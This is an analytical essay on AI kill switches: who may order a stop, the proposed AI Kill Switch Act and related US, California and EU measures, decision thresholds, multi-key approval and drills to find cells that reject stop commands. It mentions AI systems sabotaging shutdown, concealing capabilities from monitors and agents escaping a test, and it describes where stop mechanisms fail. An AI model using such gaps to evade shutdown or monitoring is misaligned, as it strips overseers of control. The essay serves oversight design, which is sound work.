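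Suppose a suspect model earns its developer $1 million an hour and is worth another $2 million an hour to customers, and the developer expects to pay for a tenth of any harm. If the developer considers only its own finances, it will keep the model running until the expected harm exceeds $10 million an hour. An official who counted everyone's gains and losses would stop it once the expected harm exceeded $3 million an hour. Lawsuits can narrow this gap. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for attacks by its agents. But a judgment may take years, and a company can't pay damages that exceed what it owns.

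The argument gives a reason to doubt that the developer would stop a system at the right time, but little reason to think an official would. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but not for lost work may stop systems too readily.

### Legal power and working switches

A government order gives a company a legal duty to stop a system, but the company still has to stop it with its own keys. If $L$ is the set of cells that the order covers and $S(k)$ the set that the company's key can stop, the order halts only the cells in

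$$L\cap S(k).$$

If the law covers only commercial services, it doesn't oblige the company to stop a dangerous copy in a research cluster, even if an engineer has a key that could stop it. And even if the law covers every copy, a key that fails in three cells leaves those cells running, however large the fine.

*The Law of Stop* offers some evidence on which gap is more common. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and the analysis retained 1,213. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. These findings are rough because they rest on language models' judgments about what might have happened. If they are right, a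 power to order a stop would do little about agents unless the law also made companies build a working switch.

Safety law has a precedent from 1893, when Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. The law left the engineer to decide when to use them.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic, an AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use, but Fable had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality,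 so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report cited in *The Law of Stop*, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The smallest stop Anthropic could perform was therefore much larger than the government had ordered. If, say, 40 per cent of users were foreign nationals, the other 60 per cent lost access although the directive didn't cover them. Anthropic had enough authority over its own systems, but it had no way to block only the group named in the order. Building one would have meant collecting and checking every user's nationality. The ban on foreign employees could also have shut out engineers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

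The government justified the suspension by citing a demonstrated bypass of those safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence justified it. An executive order President Trump signed earlier in June did not specify who could order a deployment halted.

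The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by June 26. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, restored access on June 30, and made Fable available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after the directive.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order a company to restrict an AI system or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23.

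The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interferes with it;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
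- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Read literally, the last of these could include an agent that edits a test file to make its code pass. Officials could therefore order a stop before anyone had died, but only after an incident. The bill mentions evidence of a "credible risk" only in connection with the capabilities companies may have to maintain, not as grounds for an order.

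The bill would require every covered company to be able to stop the model's output, end users' access, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the output, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to an earlier version. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill doesn't define "shut down", and its list doesn't mention revoking an agent's credentials or cutting its network connection, so a company could stop only the model's output and then argue that it had obeyed.

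The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use. Rep. Ted Lieu has said it would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to an article posted by his office.

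The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, while the bill deals with systems offered to third parties. The government could argue that the agents stopped being part of a test once they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was structured throughout.

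| Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 days after the company learns of an incident | It must report the incident to the Secretary. |
| As soon as practicable after an order | It must preserve the model weights and telemetry, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order. |
| 48 hours after an order | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider |
| 5 days after that request | The Secretary must decide, and silence counts as a refusal. |
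| 60 days after an order | Last chance to petition the federal appeals court in Washington |

A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, so a company could be shut down for a week before the Secretary answered. The court would be the first independent check, and the bill sets no deadline for its decision.

Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would ruin it. One that earns $50 billion takes in $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. The Attorney General could also go to court, which such a company would probably fear more than the fine.

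The bill also doesn't count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This would seem to cover missing permissions, such as when three cells reject a stop because of an old template. The clause encourages companies to admit such faults but gives them less reason to look for them before an emergency.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

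### Other bills in Congress

Some lawmakers would require a switch but let the developer decide when to use it, as Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed in his AI Emergency Button Act. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Kennedy's approach addresses the lack of a technical means to stop an AI system without giving officials a new power to abuse, but it doesn't address a developer's reasons to delay.

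Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further a week later with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a new federal department that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. The Senate bill and its House counterpart are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

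The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The power would cover development and apply before any harm occurred, so it fits an incident like July's better than Lieu's bill does.

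### California's order and recommendations

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to shut them down promptly and completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On September 18, 2026, he signed an executive order that revived the idea without requiring a switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports. The order gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that it told them to develop several proposals, including one for a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify on an ongoing basis. These repeated checks could find a missing permission before an emergency, whereas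 the audit in Lieu's bill would take place only after a company had confirmed that it had carried out an order.

The resulting recommendations would let state officials order an immediate halt. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would apply during judicial review, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters describes the power as a backstop for when companies refuse to act.

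This is a better trigger than the one in Lieu's bill, because officials could act before the harm and would have to show stronger evidence. But it isn't law, so California can't order such a shutdown today, and legislators can't propose bills until they return on December 7.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop some AI systems, but neither of its main provisions on this gives governments a general emergency power. Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and critical infrastructure. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. These overseers work for the organisation using the system, and the article gives officials no right to press the button. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with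 the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer whose key fails in part of the system would arguably lack that authority. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in July postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are requests, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began to apply on August 2, 2026. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, which suits a model with a lasting defect better than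 an emergency. Withdrawal from the market is also poorly suited to a model that a company uses only in its own research.

*The Law of Stop* examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, though this count doesn't show how many systems those seven cover. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. These gaps matter more than the small number of binding instruments, because even the binding rules leave companies to improvise much of the procedure.

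### Misuse, error and disruption

A government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. Lieu, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), argues for his bill on the grounds that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June directive partly supports his argument, since it shows that officials can already force a model off the market with an unpublished order. His bill would at least require a specified kind of incident, a report to Congress and access to a court. But a company that officials wrongly shut down would stay shut during its appeal, and hostile officials could exploit the broad definition of loss of control.

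Officials may also misunderstand the technology. Paul said Congress should understand it better first, and warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay, and he defends his bill as imperfect but necessary in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Lieu's thresholds partly meet Paul's concern by sparing small developers, but they don't protect a doctor whose prescription software runs on a large developer's model.

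The danger for that doctor is disruption. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. An emergency order must match the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the Secretary has no separate duty to weigh what depends on the system. Users would receive notice after the order, "to the extent practicable". Requiring the Secretary to consider the same infrastructure risks when giving an order would be a simple improvement.

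The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes a reply from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". He means that people accept powerful technology more readily when they can control it. That may be true of a switch in general, but it doesn't settle who should be able to use it.

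### Is the order real, and who carries it out?

Suppose a company receives an email at 2 a.m., apparently from the Department of Homeland Security, ordering it to shut down its main model within 90 minutes. A forger could use such a message to halt a competitor's service, and the deadline would discourage careful checks. Lieu's bill doesn't specify how a company should authenticate an order or who inside the company must carry it out.

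The department could sign its orders with a private key and give every covered company the matching public key in advance. The company would check an order much as a cell checks a stop command, but against what the law allows instead of a list of permissions. Someone at the company should also call the department on a number agreed beforehand to confirm the order, in case the key has been stolen.

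If every cell accepted the department's key directly, officials could stop a system even if the company refused. But that key would be worth stealing, and engineers would have to maintain its permissions in every cell of every covered company. It seems better for the company to verify the order centrally and then issue its own stop command. The company could still refuse, which is one reason for the large fines. *The Law of Stop* also proposes an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure layer, by whoever runs the servers.

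Within the company, the incident commander is best placed to carry out the order, because the incident key reaches every cell. But the key may not work until somebody declares an emergency, and an executive who disputes the government's order might not declare one. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance that a verified government order counts as a declaration. Its lawyers could then challenge the order while the system was paused. The commander's key should be able to suspend the system but not delete it, because Lieu's bill would require the company to preserve the model weights and telemetry. The company should check every cell before confirming that it has complied.

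Lieu's bill doesn't say when an order ends or what evidence would justify a restart. In June, Anthropic could at least work on the bypass the government had identified. A company facing a vaguer finding of lost control would not know what to fix. So an order should state the conditions for resuming, and the department should sign its permission to resume as carefully as the original order.

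## Which costs more: a missed stop, a false stop or a stolen key

An incident commander and a service owner can agree that an alert has a 5 per cent chance of signalling real danger and still disagree about whether to stop the service, because they expect different losses from a mistake. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who should activate them and when that is justified. Decision theory has a standard rule for when to stop, but it depends on the losses from a missed stop and a false stop, which nobody has measured well.

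### How much suspicion is enough

Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real. Let $F$ be the cost of a false stop, meaning what the operator and its users lose if the system halts and nothing was wrong. Let $M$ be the cost of a missed stop, meaning the extra loss from leaving the system running when the danger is real. The expected loss is $(1-p)F$ from stopping and $pM$ from continuing, so a responder should stop when

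$$pM>(1-p)F,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a missed stop is 50 times as bad as a false one, a responder should stop the system whenever the probability that the alert is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A responder who is 95 per cent sure that the alert is false should therefore still stop it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Feldgoise and colleagues define kill switches as systems for shutting down processes "believed to be contributing" to a harmful event. Such beliefs are sometimes wrong, so normal use of a switch includes some unnecessary stops.

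In the earlier example, a monitor flags 52 jobs a day, about two of them dangerous, and each flagged job has a 3.7 per cent chance of being dangerous. If $M=50F$, the company should pause all 52, even though about 50 of the pauses will be unnecessary. If $M=10F$, the threshold for pausing is 9 per cent, and the company should pause none of them without further evidence.

The same rule can help decide whether to stop now or check first. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September that it was building towards fully autonomous shutdowns for severe misalignment. Until it has them, its 30-minute limit for checking an alert applies. If the check always gives the right answer, waiting adds only the harm done in those 30 minutes. Suppose $M$ is $50F$ but the harm builds up evenly over ten hours. Half an hour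 then does a twentieth of the harm, or $2.5F$, so stopping before the check makes sense only if $p$ is above about 29 per cent. But if an agent can copy the whole customer database in five minutes, the check comes too late to prevent any harm, and the threshold is 2 per cent again.

A missing permission also raises the threshold for stopping. If a stop fails in three of 40 cells and an agent can send the stolen data from any of those three, the operator halts 37 cells but prevents little of the harm. If the gap reduces the benefit of stopping from $50F$ to $5F$, the threshold rises from 2 to 17 per cent. A responder who doesn't know about the gap will keep using 2 per cent. Systems outside the operator's reach have the same effect. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* quotes Helen Toner, executive director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,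 as saying that kill switches can fix the problem "to some extent, but not completely", partly because some AI systems run on computers that the people trying to control them don't control.

### Different estimates behind the five views

People who disagree about who should hold the power to stop usually also have different costs in mind.

| Who should be able to stop | Assumed cost of a false stop | Assumed cost of a missed stop |
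|---|---|---|
| Anyone who sees danger | Low, because a pause preserves the work | High, and rising while a witness asks for permission |
| The responsible owner | High if an outsider doesn't know what depends on the system | Mostly confined to the owner's own systems |
| An incident commander | High, but emergencies are rare | Very high if even one team's agents keep running |
| Automated monitors | A few minutes of lost work | High within seconds |
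| The state | Lower than the developer claims | Higher than the developer's own share of the harm |

Some of these estimates can be right at once because they apply to different systems. A test run that an engineer can resume in ten minutes has a low $F$ no matter who stops it. Any agent that can move money has a high $M$, regardless of its owner. The owner's view is most convincing when other departments depend on a service in ways that only the owner understands.

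The disagreement between the developer and the state is harder to resolve, because it's partly about whose losses count. In the earlier example, the developer stopped a model when the expected harm reached $10 million an hour, and the official stopped it at $3 million. If a real danger would do $100 million of harm an hour, the developer would stop the model at a 10 per cent chance of danger and the official at 3 per cent. A law that made the developer pay for more of the harm would bring those figures closer together, but better evidence about the model wouldn't.

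The size of the stop matters as much as who orders it. Suppose the danger would do 50 units of harm, needlessly halting one agent would do 1, and needlessly halting a whole company account would do 50. If either stop would remove the danger, halting the agent is justified when the probability of danger is above about 2 per cent, and halting the account when it is above 50 per cent. The responder should therefore start with the smaller stop, unless the evidence suggests that other agents are involved.

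### What 1,213 incidents can show

*The Law of Stop* analysed incidents from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The database's May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents. The article's author, Oren Perez of Bar-Ilan University's law faculty, used 80 to develop classification rules and had the language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which excluded 187 incidents. For the rest, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible.

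Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 (80 per cent) had no stop. If a company withdrew its product after the harm was complete, that did not count as a stop. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, infrastructure providers, agencies and courts accounted for the other 209.

Somebody could have used an available stop in 340 of the 972 incidents and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Perez classified the missing element as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126. By kind of harm and system, the shares were:

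| Among the 632 incidents | Missing element was legal or institutional |
|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92% |
| Societal harm | 90% |
| Informational harm | 83% |
| Physical harm | 20% |
| Agentic systems, any harm | 14% |

The agentic row covers 35 incidents, 30 of which had a technical gap. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. Six incidents are very little evidence about agents of the kind OpenAI tested in July. The breakdown was also exploratory, since Perez had not registered it in advance as a hypothesis.

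The coding is uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents and on feasibility in 60 per cent. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand, and decided the disputed cases on agents and physical harm himself. He also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. He has no agreement figure for the choice between "legal" and "technical". That choice depends heavily on the convention of counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because victims lacked a legal remedy, although reliable screening isn't technically feasible either. The legal and technical elements can both be missing, as Colgan and colleagues found when they examined whether US authorities could cut an AI system's electricity.

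A more serious limit for comparing missed and false stops is that the database consists of things that went wrong. If an operator halts a dangerous agent before it does damage, probably nobody files a report. If operators had stopped another 5,000 dangerous systems without reporting them, the true share with no stop would be 16 per cent instead of 80. The database would not normally include a harmless system that somebody stopped by mistake either, so we can't tell from these incidents whether people stop systems too rarely or too often.

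The 340 unused stops still bear on who should hold the power to stop an AI. In about a third of the incidents without a stop, somebody already had the means to act, which suggests that more authority would not have been enough.

### Adding approvers

A quorum, a rule that $k$ of $n$ key holders must approve a command, makes a stolen key less useful but makes a real stop harder to issue. Suppose five people hold keys. Each is reachable in time with probability 0.7, and a thief obtains each person's key with probability 0.01 during the year, independently of the others. The probability that at least $k$ holders are reachable, or that a thief has at least $k$ keys, is

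$$\sum_{j=k}^{5}\binom{5}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{5-j},$$

with $q=0.7$ in the first case and $q=0.01$ in the second.

| Approvals needed | Enough holders are reachable | A thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 0.098% |
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 0.001% |

Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends on how the cost of abuse, $A$, compares with the cost of a missed stop, $M$. With one emergency a year, requiring two approvals instead of one raises the risk of a missed stop by 2.8 percentage points and lowers the risk of abuse by 4.8 points, so the second approval is worthwhile if $A$ is more than about 0.6 times $M$. A third approval raises the risk of a missed stop by another 13 points and lowers the risk of abuse by less than a tenth of a point, so it is worthwhile only if $A$ is more than about 136 times $M$.

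If a stolen key can only suspend agents, the worst a thief can do with it is trigger a false stop. The thief would choose a bad moment, so suppose this stop costs ten times as much as an ordinary false stop. With $M=50F$, $A=10F=0.2M$, and one approval is enough. If the same key could also read customer data or delete models, $A$ could easily exceed $M$, and the company should require two approvals. The calculation doesn't include the time it takes to reach a second person, which favours one approval, or the chance that the second person notices an honest mistake, which favours two.

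The five approvers are again unlikely to be independent. Colleagues in the same city sleep at the same hours, and they may all store their keys in the same password manager. Suppose that, in addition to the risk of separate thefts, there is a 1 per cent chance that one break-in exposes all five keys. The risk of abuse then rises from 0.098 to about 1.1 per cent with two approvals, and from 0.001 to about 1.0 per cent with three. Requiring a third approval therefore adds almost no protection, but still makes a real stop harder.

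Shared outages similarly reduce availability. If a network failure has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off everybody, even a single approval is available only 90 per cent of the time. Adding five more holders on the same network would hardly help, but adding one in another time zone with a separate connection would.

### One credential for several clusters

The July intrusion at Hugging Face shows how much access a single stolen credential can give. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder took cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company published a fuller technical report later that month. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), one stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters. It belonged to a shared connector whose account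 had full rights because of a setup mistake. In noze's judgment, that mistake helped the intruder more at that moment than all the unknown software flaws in the attack.

Incident keys are designed to have this kind of reach, so the case is a fair warning to anyone who proposes one. A key limited to suspension is less worrying because it couldn't have opened a database.

But suspension can help an intruder. Hugging Face first noticed the attack with the help of language models that sorted its security alerts. An intruder able to suspend every agent in every cell could have suspended those models first and then worked unobserved. A company should therefore require a separate key, not the general one, to stop its defensive agents. Someone must still be able to stop a defensive agent that misbehaves, but requiring two approvals makes sense here.

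Quick revocation also limits the damage. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Revoking a stolen incident key would be more awkward because responders would lose their own means of stopping agents. The cells should accept a replacement before the old key stops working.

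### A key that cannot restart anything

Supporters of several of these views could accept a stop-only key without agreeing on $F$ and $M$, if restarting the agents requires a different key with stricter rules. When a cell receives a valid stop, it saves the agents' state and marks the workload as held. The scheduler must not restart a held workload. To release it, two people from outside the team that runs the agents must sign an order that names the cells and gives a reason.

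Blocking the restart is as important as the stop, because many schedulers relaunch programs automatically. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a commercial tool that ends an agent, prevents it from launching again and cuts its access to the company's network. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. A better key doesn't help with this, because it doesn't improve anyone's estimate of $p$.

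Restarting has the stricter rule because a mistaken restart can cause a loss of up to $M$, while a mistaken stop causes a loss of $F$. If five people hold restart keys and two must approve, a restart has to wait about 3 per cent of the time because too few of them can be reached. The wait does little harm if the stop was justified.

However, strict restart rules increase the loss from a false stop. Suppose a false stop normally lasts ten minutes, and approval of the restart extends it to two hours. If the loss is proportional to time, $F$ becomes 12 times as large. $M$ hardly changes, because after a real danger the agents stay down for repairs anyway. If $M$ is 50 times the original $F$, the threshold rises from 2 to 19 per cent, and a responder would be right to ignore many alerts that used to justify a stop. The approvers therefore need to be on duty whenever the stop key is in use, and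 restarting after an obvious false alarm should need only one of them.

A company can also restart in stages, as Anthropic did after the June directive, by releasing one cell, watching it for an hour and then releasing the others.

### Where stopping is dangerous

In the previous example, everyone could stop the agents first because suspending them was safe. Suppose instead that an agent adjusts the drug doses of patients in intensive care, and that halting it without warning would do four times as much harm as leaving a real fault running. The threshold for stopping is then 80 per cent. A thief could also hurt patients with a key that can only stop the agent. Since $A$ is at least $4M$, requiring two approvals is now better under the quorum calculation.

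Similarly, a car at speed can't simply switch off, and must first slow down and leave the lane. Stopping such a system has to mean moving it to a safe state. The dosing agent would accept no new tasks, hand its current patients to a nurse or a simpler controller, and only then halt. A hospital could let any member of the ward staff order the hand-over but require two approvals for an immediate halt. The hand-over lowers $F$ only if the replacement works. A ward with 20 patients and two nurses may have no safe state to move to, in which case the hospital should have arranged one before installing the agent.

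Requiring separate authority to restart the agent can also do harm here. If a false alarm has suspended it and one nurse is adjusting ten patients' doses by hand, every minute spent looking for two approvers adds to the risk. The clinician in charge should be able to restore a limited version that the hospital has already tested, while full operation waits for the approvers. The design settles much of the dispute for research runs and office agents, but it leaves open who may stop systems that people depend on from minute to minute.

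### Measuring the costs

Operators could measure $F$ fairly easily. For each stop, they would record how long the agents were down, what work people lost and whether the danger was real. They would also need to investigate a sample of the alerts that nobody acted on, because otherwise they couldn't tell how many of those were real.

Estimating $p$ takes longer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below the 2 per cent threshold for one kind of alert, a company would need to investigate about 150 such alerts, even if all of them turned out to be false, since $0.98^{150}\approx0.05$. At 30 alerts a year, that would take five years, so companies would learn much faster by pooling their records. For alerts where little can go wrong, they could also choose at random between pausing at once and checking first, then compare the losses.

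The quorum figures require separate data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends stand-down drills, which test whether agents lose access when someone orders them to stop. If the company also timed the key holders in these drills, it could replace the guess of 0.7 with a measured figure and see how often several people are out of reach at once. Records of lost and stolen keys would provide a measured figure to replace the guess of 0.01.

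Ordinary records can't give a good estimate of $M$ for a catastrophe that has never happened, but responders don't always need one. If they believe there is a 5 per cent chance of real danger, they should order a stop whenever $M$ is more than 19 times $F$. Two responders with that belief should therefore both order a stop, even if one estimates $M$ at 20 times $F$ and the other at 2,000 times.

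## How missing authority is discovered before or during an emergency

A responder who orders a stop assumes that every cell will carry it out, but perhaps nobody has tested this since engineers last changed the permissions. In a survey sponsored by Gravitee, which sells software for managing AI agents, only 6 per cent of respondents said they could revoke an agent's access everywhere within an hour. Gravitee benefits if potential customers are worried. Respondents were also reporting what they believed about their systems, so some of the 6 per cent may never have tried to revoke access this way.

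A company can look for missing authority by comparing its records, querying the cells, or stopping something. Each method costs more than the one before and finds faults that the cheaper ones miss.

### Comparing the records

In the easiest check, an engineer compares the list of cells where the system runs with the list of cells whose recorded rules let the key stop it, without involving the cells themselves. Any cell only on the first list is a gap. A script can do this every night, and it would have found the three cells with the old template in the earlier example.

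However, a cell that nobody registered is missing from the first list, so the script reports nothing. OpenAI's staff hadn't identified the checkpoint that kept running until July 29, so this comparison would probably have missed it. The inventory should come from a source that people don't maintain by hand, such as the cloud server bill or a sweep like the one that looks for engines outside Control Room. If a company generates both lists from the same template, they will always match, so comparing them is useless.

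The inventory has to cover credentials as well as machines, because revoking an agent's credentials is one way to stop it. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends cataloguing an AI system's execution roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong, along with the chains of trust between services. He also recommends working out in advance which parts a company can isolate without breaking its live service. Without such a catalogue, a responder might revoke an agent's main credential but leave it with a token that another service issued.

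Records can also be wrong about a cell they do include, because they show the rules someone meant to install and the cell may be running an older version.

### Asking a cell what it would do

Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on clusters of machines, can check whether its actual rules would allow an action. An administrator submits an access review that names a user, an action and a resource, and the cluster returns the result. Large cloud providers offer similar policy simulators for their own permissions. Neither tool carries out the action, so a script can check every cell each night without interrupting any work.

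The script can easily check the wrong permission, though. Suppose an agent runs as a Kubernetes job, and the script confirms that the engineer may delete the running copy of the agent. When the engineer deletes it, Kubernetes starts a replacement because the job is still active. To keep the agent down, the engineer has to suspend the job itself, which requires a different permission.

An access review also covers only some of the six checks that a cell should make before it obeys a stop. The administrator supplies the user's name, so the review doesn't show whether the cell trusts the key that signs that user's orders. It also doesn't show whether a slow clock would make the cell discard the order as stale. Kubernetes applies many local rules, such as a freeze on changes, at a later stage that the review doesn't reach. A dry run tests those rules by passing a real request through them and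 discarding the result.

Even a dry run can mislead if it reaches the cell by a different route from the real order. The script might use a management network while a firewall blocks the stop console, so a real order would not get through even though it was authorised.

A company could close most of these gaps with a rehearsal order. The console would sign a stop command with the real key and send it by the real route, with a field that marks it as a test. Each cell would run all six checks and report the result without halting anything. The signature has to cover the test field. Otherwise an intruder could remove the field and cause an outage, or add it to a genuine stop so that the cells only rehearsed it. Cells with old software might ignore a field they don't recognise and stop for real, so engineers should try the rehearsal on one unimportant cell first.

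The results are sensitive too, because an intruder or an agent with a list of the cells that would reject a stop command could use it to choose where to hide. The company should limit who can run a rehearsal and keep the results where its agents can't read them.

### Stopping something real

None of these checks shows that a halted program stays halted, so at some point somebody has to stop a real one. Most companies will want to start with a few cells. If three cells out of 40 would refuse the order, and engineers choose $n$ cells at random for a drill, the chance that they include at least one of the three is

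$$1-\frac{(40-n)(39-n)(38-n)}{40\cdot39\cdot38}.$$

A drill that tests five randomly chosen cells has only a 34 per cent chance of finding the fault, and it takes 25 cells to reach 95 per cent. Choosing cells deliberately works much better. If the three bad cells share an old template, a drill that includes one cell built from each template will always find the fault.

Another option is to run a small, harmless agent in every cell and stop them all regularly. Covering 40 cells this way takes about as many computing resources as running 40 idle programs. But the test agents have to carry the same labels as the real ones, or the drill will test the wrong permission. The drill also won't reveal a rule that applies only to the live service, such as one that requires a second approver.

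A drill also shows how long a stop takes. Pan, in *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, adds up the delays for a typical switch that works by changing a setting. The change takes about a fifth of a second to reach the control service and up to three seconds to spread between regions. A cache may then hold the old value for 30 to 60 seconds, and each program may check for a new value only once a minute. The worst-case total is about two minutes, even though every team chose a sensible default. Pan's figures are estimates of common settings, but any company can measure its own delay by timing a drill from the keypress to the agent's last request.

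Pan suggests that responders' instructions state how long a stop should take and what to do if it takes longer. In one example, the setting is expected to take effect in 45 seconds. If the agent is still active after 60 seconds, the responder should start removing its code, which takes about eight minutes. Without an expected time, responders may wait a long time for a stop that has already failed.

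Pan also explains why teams rarely measure this. One team builds the agent, a second runs the settings service and a third controls the release of new code, so none of them is responsible for the stop as a whole. Pan proposes a single owner who can require changes from every team involved. Permissions need such an owner too, because the engineer who discovers that a cell rejects the stop key often lacks the authority to change that cell's rules.

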